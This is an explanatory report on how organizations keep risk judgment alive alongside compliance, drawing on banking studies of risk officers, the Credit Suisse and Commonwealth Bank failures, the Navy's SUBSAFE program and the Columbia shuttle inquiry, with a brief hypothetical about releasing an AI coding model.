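# Organizational designs that preserve risk judgment alongside compliance

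## What is risk judgment, and how can compliance crowd it out?

Banks, airlines, oil companies and developers of advanced AI systems try to control serious risks by writing rules and checking that staff follow them, and by relying on people to think about the particular case. Risk judgment is a reasoned view of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it is, and whether to go ahead. Compliance means meeting stated rules, standards or commitments and being able to show it. An organization needs both, but it can have a great deal of compliance with very little risk judgment.

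In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a new version of an AI model that writes and runs code for business customers. The release checklist has forty items, and all have been truthfully marked complete. Testers have tried to get weapons instructions out of the model and recorded its refusals, the security team has signed its form, and the lawyers have approved the terms of use. But three weeks earlier, another team gave the model standing access to customers' live databases so that it could finish long jobs overnight, and the testers ran every test on the list without that access. Nobody has considered what happens if the model misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's records. An auditor checking compliance would compare the paperwork with the checklist and find nothing wrong. Someone exercising risk judgment would have started by asking what the new version can do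 that the old one could not.

The company can add a forty-first item afterwards, but that item will cover only database access, not the next hazard that nobody has thought to write down. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, sort risks into three types to show where rules work and where they don't. Preventable risks, such as bribery or a breakdown in a routine process, come from inside the company and bring it no benefit, and rules handle them well. Strategy risks are those a company accepts on purpose for a return, as BP did when it drilled for oil deep under the Gulf of Mexico. External risks, such as earthquakes and market crashes, are outside its control. Kaplan and Mikes call a compliance approach "wholly inadequate" for strategy and external risks and argue for open discussion instead. The database access in the invented case is a strategy risk because the company wanted the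 feature.

### The three lines model

Many large firms divide the work of controlling risk according to the three lines model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), part of the international guidelines for banks and their regulators, gives the current definitions. Business units, the first line, take risks and remain accountable for managing them. The second line is independent of the business and has two functions. Risk management identifies, measures and reports risk across the bank, and compliance monitors whether the bank follows laws, codes and its own policies. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two and gives the board assurance.

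The exact origin of the three lines of defence model is unknown. According to Turner (2022), *Three lines of defence*, Britain's financial regulator said in 2003 that a number of firms had already adopted it, and it spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 percent of whom reported that their organization followed the model. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88 percent overall and 96 percent among financial institutions. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk.

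Compliance and risk management both sit in the second line partly because both have to watch the business from outside it. Regulators also treat rule-breaking as a risk in its own right. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance functions* (2026) defines compliance risk as the sanctions, financial loss or reputational harm a bank may suffer for failing to follow laws, rules or codes of conduct. The guidelines call compliance "a core risk management activity" and accept that some banks put parts of it inside a general risk management group.

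This arrangement is sensible, but compliance risk, so defined, covers only the bank's own losses from breaking a rule or code. A hazard that involves no breach creates no compliance risk, however large it is. If one department handles both compliance and risk judgment, it is likely to do the compliance work first, because that work has filing deadlines and a regulator waiting.

The second line's independence also has limits. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the most widely used version of the model, allows firms to blend first- and second-line roles and describes the second line as "never fully independent from management", regardless of reporting lines. Schuett reviews critics who argue that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the business and may not realize that they see only what the business chooses to show them.

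### How compliance crowds out judgment

The crowding out works through blame, measurement and time.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gives the fullest account of blame in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that from the mid-1990s professions, companies and governments put increasing effort into managing secondary risk, and that internal control systems, which left trails of documents, made this easier.

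A documented step protects the person who took it. If a system fails, an engineer who completed the required form can point to it, but one who wrote that she thought the system was safe enough, and why, is on record as having been wrong. Power gives the example of university references. Referees grew cautious, their letters became bland, and employers began hiring consultants to get the information the letters no longer contained. He considers this "completely rational" for each person involved, which makes it hard to reverse, since nobody gains by being the first to stop. The result is defensive compliance, which means following and documenting procedure mainly to avoid blame, whether or not it reduces risk.

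Power's evidence is thin, consisting of well-chosen examples and a reading of twenty years of accountancy magazines that he calls impressionistic. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, looked more systematically. They surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, meaning that they had protected themselves by passing over the option that was best for the organization. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17 percent reported five or more. The researchers linked such decisions to teams that respond to failure by looking for a culprit. A defensive decision need not involve a checklist; a standard example is hiring consultants to endorse a choice already made. The survey therefore supports Power's claim about motive more than his claim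 about paperwork. Government bodies may behave similarly. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, studied six British systems of risk regulation, half of which faced strong outside demands for openness, and found that responses to those demands were broadly consistent with an emphasis on preventing blame.

Measurement can also crowd out risk judgment, though less visibly. Managers can count completed training courses, overdue actions and audit findings, but not the accidents that a good question prevented. Power notes that auditors have tended to give opinions on management's processes because effectiveness itself is so elusive. Turner observes that managers in financial firms often answer for the number of audit findings rather than for overall risk performance, so they work to get clean reports.

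When Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive in 2007, he promised to put safety first. Kaplan and Mikes recount that his new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and forbade texting while driving. It is much easier to see whether a cup has a lid than to see how likely a deep-water well is to blow out. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Kaplan and Mikes argue that rules like Hayward's do nothing about such a disaster and can encourage a "checklist mentality" in which people stop challenging one another.

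Compliance can also take time away from risk judgment, because the people who know enough to judge a hazard are often the same people who fill in the forms about it. Power expects staff in a heavily documented system to spend more of their hours on secondary risk and to lose sight of primary risk. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, make a similar distinction for industrial safety. "Safety work" is everything an organization does in the name of safety, and the "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is largely a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries. Consistent with this argument, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative tasks and often could not name an objective for what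 they were doing. An observational study like this can't establish that the same people would have found more hazards with less paperwork.

### What compliance does well

Organizations still need rules, because people making frontline decisions, such as a control-room operator responding to an alarm, cannot carry out a fresh risk analysis each time. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance*, Hopkins argues that risk management gives these people very little guidance, and that organizations should turn its conclusions into rules for them wherever possible. More controversially, he extends the argument to design and investment decisions.

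One of his cases is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed fifteen people in and around temporary trailers. BP had a general rule on where buildings could stand, but let a site-specific risk analysis override it. A team had done the analysis to justify putting trailers much closer to a vent, at one point 120 feet away. The team did not understand the method it was using, and following the rule would have been safer than relying on the team's judgment.

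Rules also keep decisions consistent across similar cases, no matter who is on shift or how persuasive the project manager is. They pass on lessons from old accidents to people who never heard of them. They also limit the harm bad judgment can do, a protection BP removed at Texas City. A design that protects risk judgment must therefore supplement compliance without weakening it.

### Five designs and three tests

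Organizations have tried at least five ways of doing this:

- An independent challenge function consists of people outside the team that wants to proceed, whose job is to test its risk assessment and who can change the decision.
- In an outcome-focused review, a supervisor such as a bank regulator examines how much risk the organization actually carries, as well as whether its procedures are in order.
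- An affirmative safety argument, or safety case, obliges the team to argue from evidence that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
- Protected dissent gives staff a formal right to record disagreement with a risk decision, get a reasoned answer and suffer no retaliation.
- Rotation replaces reviewers at set intervals, before they grow too comfortable with the people and the work they review.

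The same three tests apply to each design. Does it bring out bad news that a checklist misses? Does it change decisions? Does it keep working under commercial or schedule pressure?

A design can pass one test and fail the next. By Kaplan and Mikes's account, risk managers at the banks that failed in 2007–2008 did warn about concentrated and heavily indebted positions, but executives routinely ignored them. (Kaplan and Mikes compare a few firms whose fate they already knew, so this illustrates the point but is weak evidence for it.) At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, by contrast, a board of independent experts sets the reserves of money and time that each project must hold: 10 to 20 percent of cost for a simple extension of an earlier mission, and 50 to 75 percent for a component that has never worked before. The board's doubts are hard to ignore because they are built into the budget, and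 the laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover the reserve. Whether a design holds up under pressure needs a separate test, because one that works in a quiet year may fail in the week before a launch, when people need it most.

### What the evidence can show

Disasters are rare, which makes it hard to study how organizational design affects them. Suppose that one firm in a hundred has a disaster each year and that some design halves the rate. A researcher would need about 4,700 firm-years with the design and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With fifty firms in each group, that would take more than ninety years. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as loan losses, share prices or managers' self-reports.

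Organizations also choose their designs, or have designs forced on them. A cautious board is more likely both to appoint a powerful chief risk officer, the executive who heads the second-line risk function, and to turn down a reckless deal, so its bank may do well even if the officer achieves nothing. The bias can also run the other way. Turner describes how a US bank regulator fined Citigroup $400 million over weak risk management and controls, then ordered it to spell out responsibility for risk in every front-line and independent risk unit. In a simple comparison, the elaborate structure at a bank like that would look harmful because it would appear alongside a poor record.

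Schuett adds that randomized trials of organizational structures aren't feasible, and that firms implement the three lines model so differently that comparisons mean little. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) go further in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, describing their whole field as stagnating for lack of empirical progress.

Statistical studies can still show that a design and an outcome go together across many real organizations. They come closer to showing cause when something external, such as a new law, makes some firms change and not others. The paper on the German survey calls a blaming team climate a major cause of defensive decisions, but the survey found only a correlation. The same managers reported both the climate and the decisions at a single moment, and a disgruntled manager might well exaggerate both. Bosses also passed the survey invitations down to their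 subordinates. The paper suggests that bosses with something to hide may not have forwarded them, which would make 2.5 in ten an underestimate. Managers with a grievance may have been keener to answer, which would inflate the figure.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 315 managers in a large organization responded to scenarios. Managers made more defensive choices when the scenario combined a team in which it was unsafe to speak up with a leader who lacked authenticity. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team, but did not reduce defensive choices further when the team was already safe. Because the researchers set the conditions, the experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but the managers' careers were not at stake.

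Accident inquiries examine decisions made when the stakes were real, often using documents and testimony that no researcher could obtain. The US commission on Deepwater Horizon traced the explosion to management failures that left people unable to identify, evaluate and communicate the risks they faced. An inquiry can establish in detail how a warning got lost. But investigators know the outcome before they start, and they study only cases where something went wrong. They do not count the companies that had the same habits but no accident, so they cannot tell how much those habits raised the odds of one.

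## Do independent risk functions make banks safer?

Banking offers the best statistical evidence on independent challenge. Nearly every large bank has a separate risk function, listed banks disclose some information about its seniority and pay, and their losses are public.

### From limit to veto

Suppose a trading desk wants to finance a hedge fund that is buying large stakes in a few technology companies. Before the desk proposes the deal, the second line has usually set limits on how much the bank could lose to one client or in one market under stated assumptions. If the deal is within the limits, the desk goes ahead. If it breaks a limit or involves a new kind of product, a risk officer reviews it and may ask for more collateral or a smaller position. If the desk and the officer cannot agree, they escalate the dispute to their managers and eventually to a committee or the chief risk officer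 (CRO).

At some banks the risk function can veto a deal, while at others it only advises and the head of the business can proceed despite its objection. Similarly, breaching a limit may stop all further trading with the client or only start a written discussion.

The Basel Committee's corporate governance guidelines aim to make the risk function hard to ignore. They call for a chief risk officer (CRO) with enough stature, independence, resources and access to the board. The CRO should not be responsible for any business that earns revenue, or double as finance chief or head of operations. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal, and should be able to meet the CRO without other executives present. If a CRO leaves, the bank should disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

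US regulators explained in more detail what makes a challenge work, though only for the mathematical models that banks use to value assets and predict losses. A bad model can mislead everyone who relies on it. In 2011 guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, they asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. Under the guidance, reviewers need incentives to find fault, the competence to follow the mathematics, and influence. The incentives are stronger when reviewers are separate from the developers and the reviewers' pay does not depend on the model's adoption. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organization and support from senior management.

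Regulators rescinded SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, along with several related documents listed in the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models as too "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Incentives, competence and influence are still useful categories for analyzing a challenge function. Most statistical studies of banks measure influence, because company filings report pay and rank but usually not competence.

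### Banks with powerful risk officers

The best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012), covers 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. It uses an index built from six facts about each bank in each year. Four concerned the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

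They compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 percent. When the researchers compared banks with one another between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher on the index went with 5.4 percent lower tail risk the following year, or an average loss of about 4.4 percent instead of 4.7. When they compared each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2 percent lower, or an average loss of about 4.1 percent. Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis.

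These results may reflect how cautious the banks already were rather than an effect of their risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This looks more like a lasting difference in caution between banks than a result of learning from the crisis.

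Comparing each bank with itself controls for risk appetite only if that appetite stays constant. It doesn't help if a new chief executive makes the bank more cautious and promotes the CRO in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much *other* banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. The association with lower tail risk remained. This method works only if nothing else that happened to banks of that size affected their later risk, which is a lot to assume. Ellul and Yerramilli say that the effect of a stronger risk function is very difficult to separate from that of a change in risk appetite, and claim only that changing risk appetite cannot account for the whole result.

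It is also unclear which part of the index matters. When the researchers replaced it with separate measures of the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither was significantly associated with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight. Having a CRO could not explain the differences between banks, because by 2008 every bank in the sample had one, under a broad definition of the title.

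A CRO's influence may depend on whom the CRO reports to. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared banks' reporting lines in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose CRO reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Having the CRO on the executive board made no significant difference.

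Those very large effects rest on very few banks. Of the 85 banks whose reporting line the researchers knew, seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, the group's average would have been ten points lower. The reporting lines date from before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused them, and the result held when the researchers controlled for each bank's performance in 1998. But they could not rule out that some other difference between those thirteen banks and the rest explained the result.

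In the same study, having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting the committee held in a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, this means a committee had to meet more than six times a year to be associated with higher returns than having no committee, while the average was about four meetings.

Lenders that sell their mortgages to investors have less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that stronger risk departments partly offset this problem in subprime lending. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study measured a department's strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Loans from lenders where that share was larger defaulted less often. The study's strength is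 that it used an outside source of variation in how easily lenders could sell their loans. It had no such source for risk managers' pay, which the lenders set themselves, so again, more cautious lenders may have both paid risk managers a larger share and made safer loans.

### When the law required a risk officer

A better test would be to force some banks to appoint a CRO and see what happens. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010 in response to the crisis, came close to doing this. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a CRO, and those with at least $10 billion to have a board risk committee.

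*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compares banks that had to add a chief risk officer (CRO) or risk committee with banks that already met the requirements when the law passed. Risk fell after the law passed, but it did not fall further in the banks that had to make changes, which suggests that the new officers and committees did not cause the fall. There was also weak evidence that appointing a CRO increased risk.

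The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds, since these banks are probably alike in most other respects. They again found no effect from risk committees. They could not make this comparison for CROs because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) later explained. The finding on CROs therefore depends on the simpler before-and-after comparison, in a period when the same law was changing much else about banking. A sample this small could also miss a modest benefit.

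Two explanations could reconcile this study with Ellul and Yerramilli's. Strong risk functions may reduce risk, but the law may have produced weak ones. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted an executive as a CRO if the title contained the word "risk", and they could not tell from company filings whether the person was competent or reported to the right people. Alternatively, strong risk functions may have had little effect themselves and been a sign of banks that were already careful. The Dodd-Frank study doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that a regulator can make a bank safer by requiring it to appoint a CRO.

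Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that US banks used more derivatives after hiring a CRO, and attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have just done something responsible to feel freer to take risks. Hines and Peters studied financial institutions that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

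### One bank's mortgage desk

The strongest evidence that independent review can work comes from mortgage lending. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer met each applicant and entered their details into the bank's computer, which produced a credit rating. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, who worked in another city, never met the applicant and made the final decision.

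The bank paid loan officers for volume and risk managers a fixed salary. If too many loans went bad, colleagues blamed risk management. There was an understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications, which kept them from refusing everything. They approved about 80 percent.

In May 2009 the bank lowered the threshold, so risk managers began to review some kinds of application that loan officers had previously approved alone. Default rates fell sharply on those loans but not on others. Berg also compared applications on either side of the threshold. Among loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the property's value, loan officers could approve borrowers with a rating of 5 alone, and 4.36 percent of those borrowers defaulted after the change. Borrowers with a rating of 6 were rated riskier but needed a risk manager's approval, and only 2.54 percent defaulted. Berg estimates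 that review by a risk manager cut defaults by more than half. Turning down a fifth of applications at random would not have changed the default rate, so risk managers must have been rejecting the riskier applications, or loan officers must have been sending them better ones.

Loan officers might have adjusted an applicant's details to avoid review, but Berg got much the same result when he used the figures they had first entered.

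This is strong evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from one bank and one product. Mortgage approvals are small decisions that a bank makes thousands of times, and it learns within a couple of years whether each was right. Fewer defaults also may not mean higher profits, since some rejected applicants would have repaid. Still, a mortgage reviewer had to approve each risky loan before the bank made it, a power that the Dodd-Frank Act could not guarantee to a new CRO.

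### What risk managers do all day

Statistics on pay and reporting lines reveal little about how risk managers win arguments. The accounting scholar Anette Mikes interviewed risk staff to find out. Her paper *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011) draws on detailed case studies of two banks and 53 further interviews at five others between 2001 and 2010.

She found two cultures among risk staff. In some banks they were what she calls quantitative enthusiasts. They worked to measure more kinds of risk and combine them into totals, and they guarded the independence of their numbers. This gave them a clear area of responsibility, but it could be remote from the bank's large decisions. Such a department can produce reports on schedule for years without changing anyone's mind. In other banks the staff were sceptical of models. They used numbers as a starting point, outlined what might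 go wrong and gave senior managers their own opinion. That brought them closer to the decisions, but an opinion is harder for an outsider to check than a calculation.

*How Experts Gain Influence* (2013), a later paper by Mikes, Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo, compares the risk groups at two British banks it calls Saxon and Anglo. The groups had similar formal standing, but Saxon's took part in important work across the bank, while Anglo's was little noticed outside its own specialty. Saxon's risk managers looked for new problems where they could apply their expertise, made tools that other people wanted to use, worked with business managers in person and explained technical results in terms those managers understood; Anglo's did only some of this.

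An organization chart would not have shown the difference, which may be one reason studies based on company filings find mixed results. But Mikes and her colleagues studied influence and did not measure whether Saxon lost less money, and an influential risk manager can also be wrong.

### Two banks where challenge changed nothing

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022 and failed in March 2023. Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Credit Suisse also got into serious trouble, even though they had risk officers, committees and limits.

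In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank for breaking money-laundering laws. Among other things, the bank had been late with more than 53,000 reports of large cash deposits through its machines. The banking regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, appointed a three-person panel to find out how such a well-run and profitable bank had let this happen.

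According to the panel's 2018 report, internal auditors gave the bank's anti-money-laundering controls a failing "red" rating in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The audit reports went to the board's audit committee, which did not press management hard enough to fix the problem. The panel said that the bank's system for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice" and that its compliance department lacked experience and resources.

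The panel concluded that the three red ratings had so little effect partly because years of high profits had made the bank complacent. The bank's leaders paid closer attention to financial risks than to operational ones. Senior managers valued consensus and rarely criticized one another. Several departments shared responsibility for the controls, so no single executive had to answer for them. Until the lawsuit, poor risk outcomes had hardly reduced senior managers' bonuses. The panel's recommendations included having staff ask "should we?" as well as "can we?" The regulator made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had fixed the problems.

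At Credit Suisse the warnings were about a single client. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, used swaps to bet on the shares of a few companies. Under these contracts the bank paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank usually bought the shares itself as a hedge, so it was safe as long as Archegos could pay. Archegos put up a deposit, called margin, in case it couldn't. Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020. In March 2021 the shares fell, Archegos defaulted and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

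The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and published the firm's report that July. According to the report, by the summer of 2020 the credit risk department's estimate of what Archegos could cost the bank was more than ten times the $20 million limit. In September a committee of senior business and risk executives discussed the client and asked for better terms. It did not discuss Archegos again until March 8, 2021, less than three weeks before the default.

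Meanwhile, staff in the business tried to persuade Archegos to accept margin that rose with the risk of its positions. Archegos kept putting off the conversation, and the bank went on trading with it. From March 11 until the default, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion it owed under existing contracts and let it add to its positions.

Credit Suisse's risk staff knew enough to object, but a breach had no automatic consequence. Archegos could exceed its limit for months while everyone involved agreed that something should be done, and a tougher line might have sent a valued client to a rival bank. The report found that the necessary controls were largely in place, and it blames both the business and the risk function for failing to act on what they knew. Delay let Archegos keep the money, whereas at the mortgage lender that Berg studied, delay by the risk manager kept the borrower from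 getting it.

### Should risk staff sit inside the business?

Some critics think a separate second line is a mistake. They argue that its staff know too little to challenge the business, and that traders may feel less need to ask whether a deal is wise if somebody else is responsible for saying no.

Some evidence supports both complaints. Much of what a loan officer learns about a borrower is soft information, which rests on one person's impressions, rather than hard information, such as an income statement, which someone else can check later. Berg cites a study by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating their soft information. He also cites laboratory experiments by Falk and Kosfeld, which suggest that people put in less effort when they feel controlled. Pernell and colleagues' finding on derivatives fits the same pattern.

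Berg's own results are the best evidence against the critics. His risk managers knew less than the loan officers and had never met the borrowers. The bank also didn't hold loan officers responsible for bad loans, which is what the critics fear. Defaults still fell by more than half. Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church's procedure for naming saints, who "doesn't know more" than the candidate's supporters but has different incentives. Someone who gains nothing from a loan is more likely to notice that the house needs a new roof the borrowers haven't budgeted for.

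It is unclear how far this reply extends. A mortgage file is mostly hard information, and the risk manager could ask for the rest by telephone. But a reviewer judging a new kind of derivative, or any technology that only its developers understand, may not know what to ask for.

Many banks therefore compromise by placing risk staff inside business units. JP Morgan's private bank did this from 2007, according to Kaplan and Mikes. Its risk managers worked alongside the portfolio managers and questioned their assumptions face to face, but reported to both a central risk department and the head of the business. Kaplan and Mikes warn that people in this position can "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them.

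Credit Suisse had a risk team embedded in the business that dealt with Archegos. The team's head had come from the sales side, where Archegos had been a client of his. The bank's separate credit risk department left the business to negotiate for more margin. A central risk department can guard against this by choosing the embedded staff, setting their pay and keeping the power to stop trading when a client is over its limit.

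## How do engineering organizations separate safety decisions from schedule pressure?

Some organizations that build submarines and spacecraft have a technical authority, an engineering office with its own budget and reporting line. This office writes a system's safety requirements, and only it can waive them. Few banks give risk staff a comparable power to halt a deal on their own authority.

Suppose a pipe joint on a submarine fails inspection two weeks before the boat is due to leave the shipyard. Under a technical authority, the shipyard has to repair the joint unless an engineer who is not responsible for the budget or the delivery date agrees to accept it. The project manager still runs the project but cannot waive the requirement to save time. If the shipyard worked like a bank, the manager would own the risk and would weigh any objection from a second-line officer against the cost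 of a late delivery.

### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure, according to Sullivan's testimony to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). At its last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. It believes spray then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

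Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow program that covers a submarine's watertightness and its ability to recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three offices. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority sets the standards through engineers who each hold a formal warrant for one technical area. These engineers must identify the risk before they approve any exception. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work.

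Before a submarine goes on sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Any of them can stop the process over a problem until the problem is resolved. A second review follows the trials, before the boat may operate without restrictions. The separation is incomplete because the official who certifies a new submarine is also the executive in charge of building submarines.

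The file they review consists of what the Navy calls objective quality evidence: weld records, pressure tests, material records and the signatures of the people who did the work. Without this evidence, the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", Sullivan said. If a shipyard later opens any part that SUBSAFE covers, it has to produce new evidence that it restored that part properly.

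Auditors check a sample of the work on each new or overhauled submarine, along with the evidence for it. They also periodically audit the organizations involved, including shipyards, engineering offices and the U.S. Navy's headquarters. In a slide presentation, the Navy explains the effort partly by cost and schedule pressure, and adds that an honest mistake can be as deadly as malpractice.

Nearly all of SUBSAFE's work is compliance. Risk judgment goes into writing the requirements and deciding on exceptions, and SUBSAFE reserves both tasks for specialists who have no deadline to meet. At Texas City, by contrast, BP let a team that did not understand its own analysis decide on the exception for trailers. SUBSAFE's audits can't find a hazard that the requirements leave out, so someone in the technical authority has to think of it.

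SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, has also had lapses. By the mid-1980s it was more than twenty years old and had never lost a certified submarine, but new audits and a series of component failures led the Navy's chief engineer to appoint a senior group to examine it. The group found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

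### What the loss record proves

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in the forty years before Sullivan testified, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

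The old rate is a poor guide, though. Only three of the sixteen sank after the Second World War, and two of those sank after accidents that better pipe joints would not have prevented, one a battery explosion and the other a collision. If the yearly risk had stayed the same from 1945 to 2026, there would be about a 4 percent chance of at least three of the four postwar losses coming before SUBSAFE. That figure slightly overstates the evidence that the risk fell, because the Navy started the program in response to a loss, so the years just before it were bound to look bad. Submarines and the size of the fleet also changed a great deal over the period.

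The record therefore shows that certified submarines very rarely sink, but not how much of that is due to SUBSAFE, let alone to its separation of powers. The better argument for the program is that it addresses faults the Navy found in Thresher's construction and maintenance.

### Columbia and the safety staff who stayed silent

A joint NASA and Navy team finished an interim report on SUBSAFE in December 2002. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

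After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the field centers still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but in 2003 the shuttle program was still buying safety services from the centers, so its budget determined how much safety work it got. One official at the Johnson Space Center held overlapping posts for the center, the program and headquarters, and in one review he had to independently assess his own activities.

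The shuttle program also controlled its own waivers. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. The program had waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The accident investigation board wrote that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, since in a dangerous operation those who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe. The engineers resorted to a computer model, although the foam that had hit the wing was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their briefing took forty minutes, and the team managing the mission spent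 three minutes on the subject. The safety staff at these meetings said very little.

The board recommended a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, verify launch readiness independently and decide what counted as an anomaly. Deciding what counted as an anomaly mattered because NASA entered foam strikes in its problem database only if someone had declared them anomalies, which hid how common they were.

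The board also wanted headquarters to directly control the shuttle's safety staff, but it did not think a better safety office would be enough. It pointed to Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion, where the engineers who control the technical requirements are also responsible for safety. A bank's second line is closer to the arrangement the board was criticizing, in which overseers monitor decisions that others make.

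The board's numerical evidence concerned the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Rockets in the Air Force program failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The board attributed the difference to the checks, but the figures came from a briefing at a forum run by the Aerospace Corporation, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in age and design. The board also chose its models of good practice knowing that they had good records, and did not look for organizations that had technical authorities but poor records.

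### How NASA carried out the recommendation

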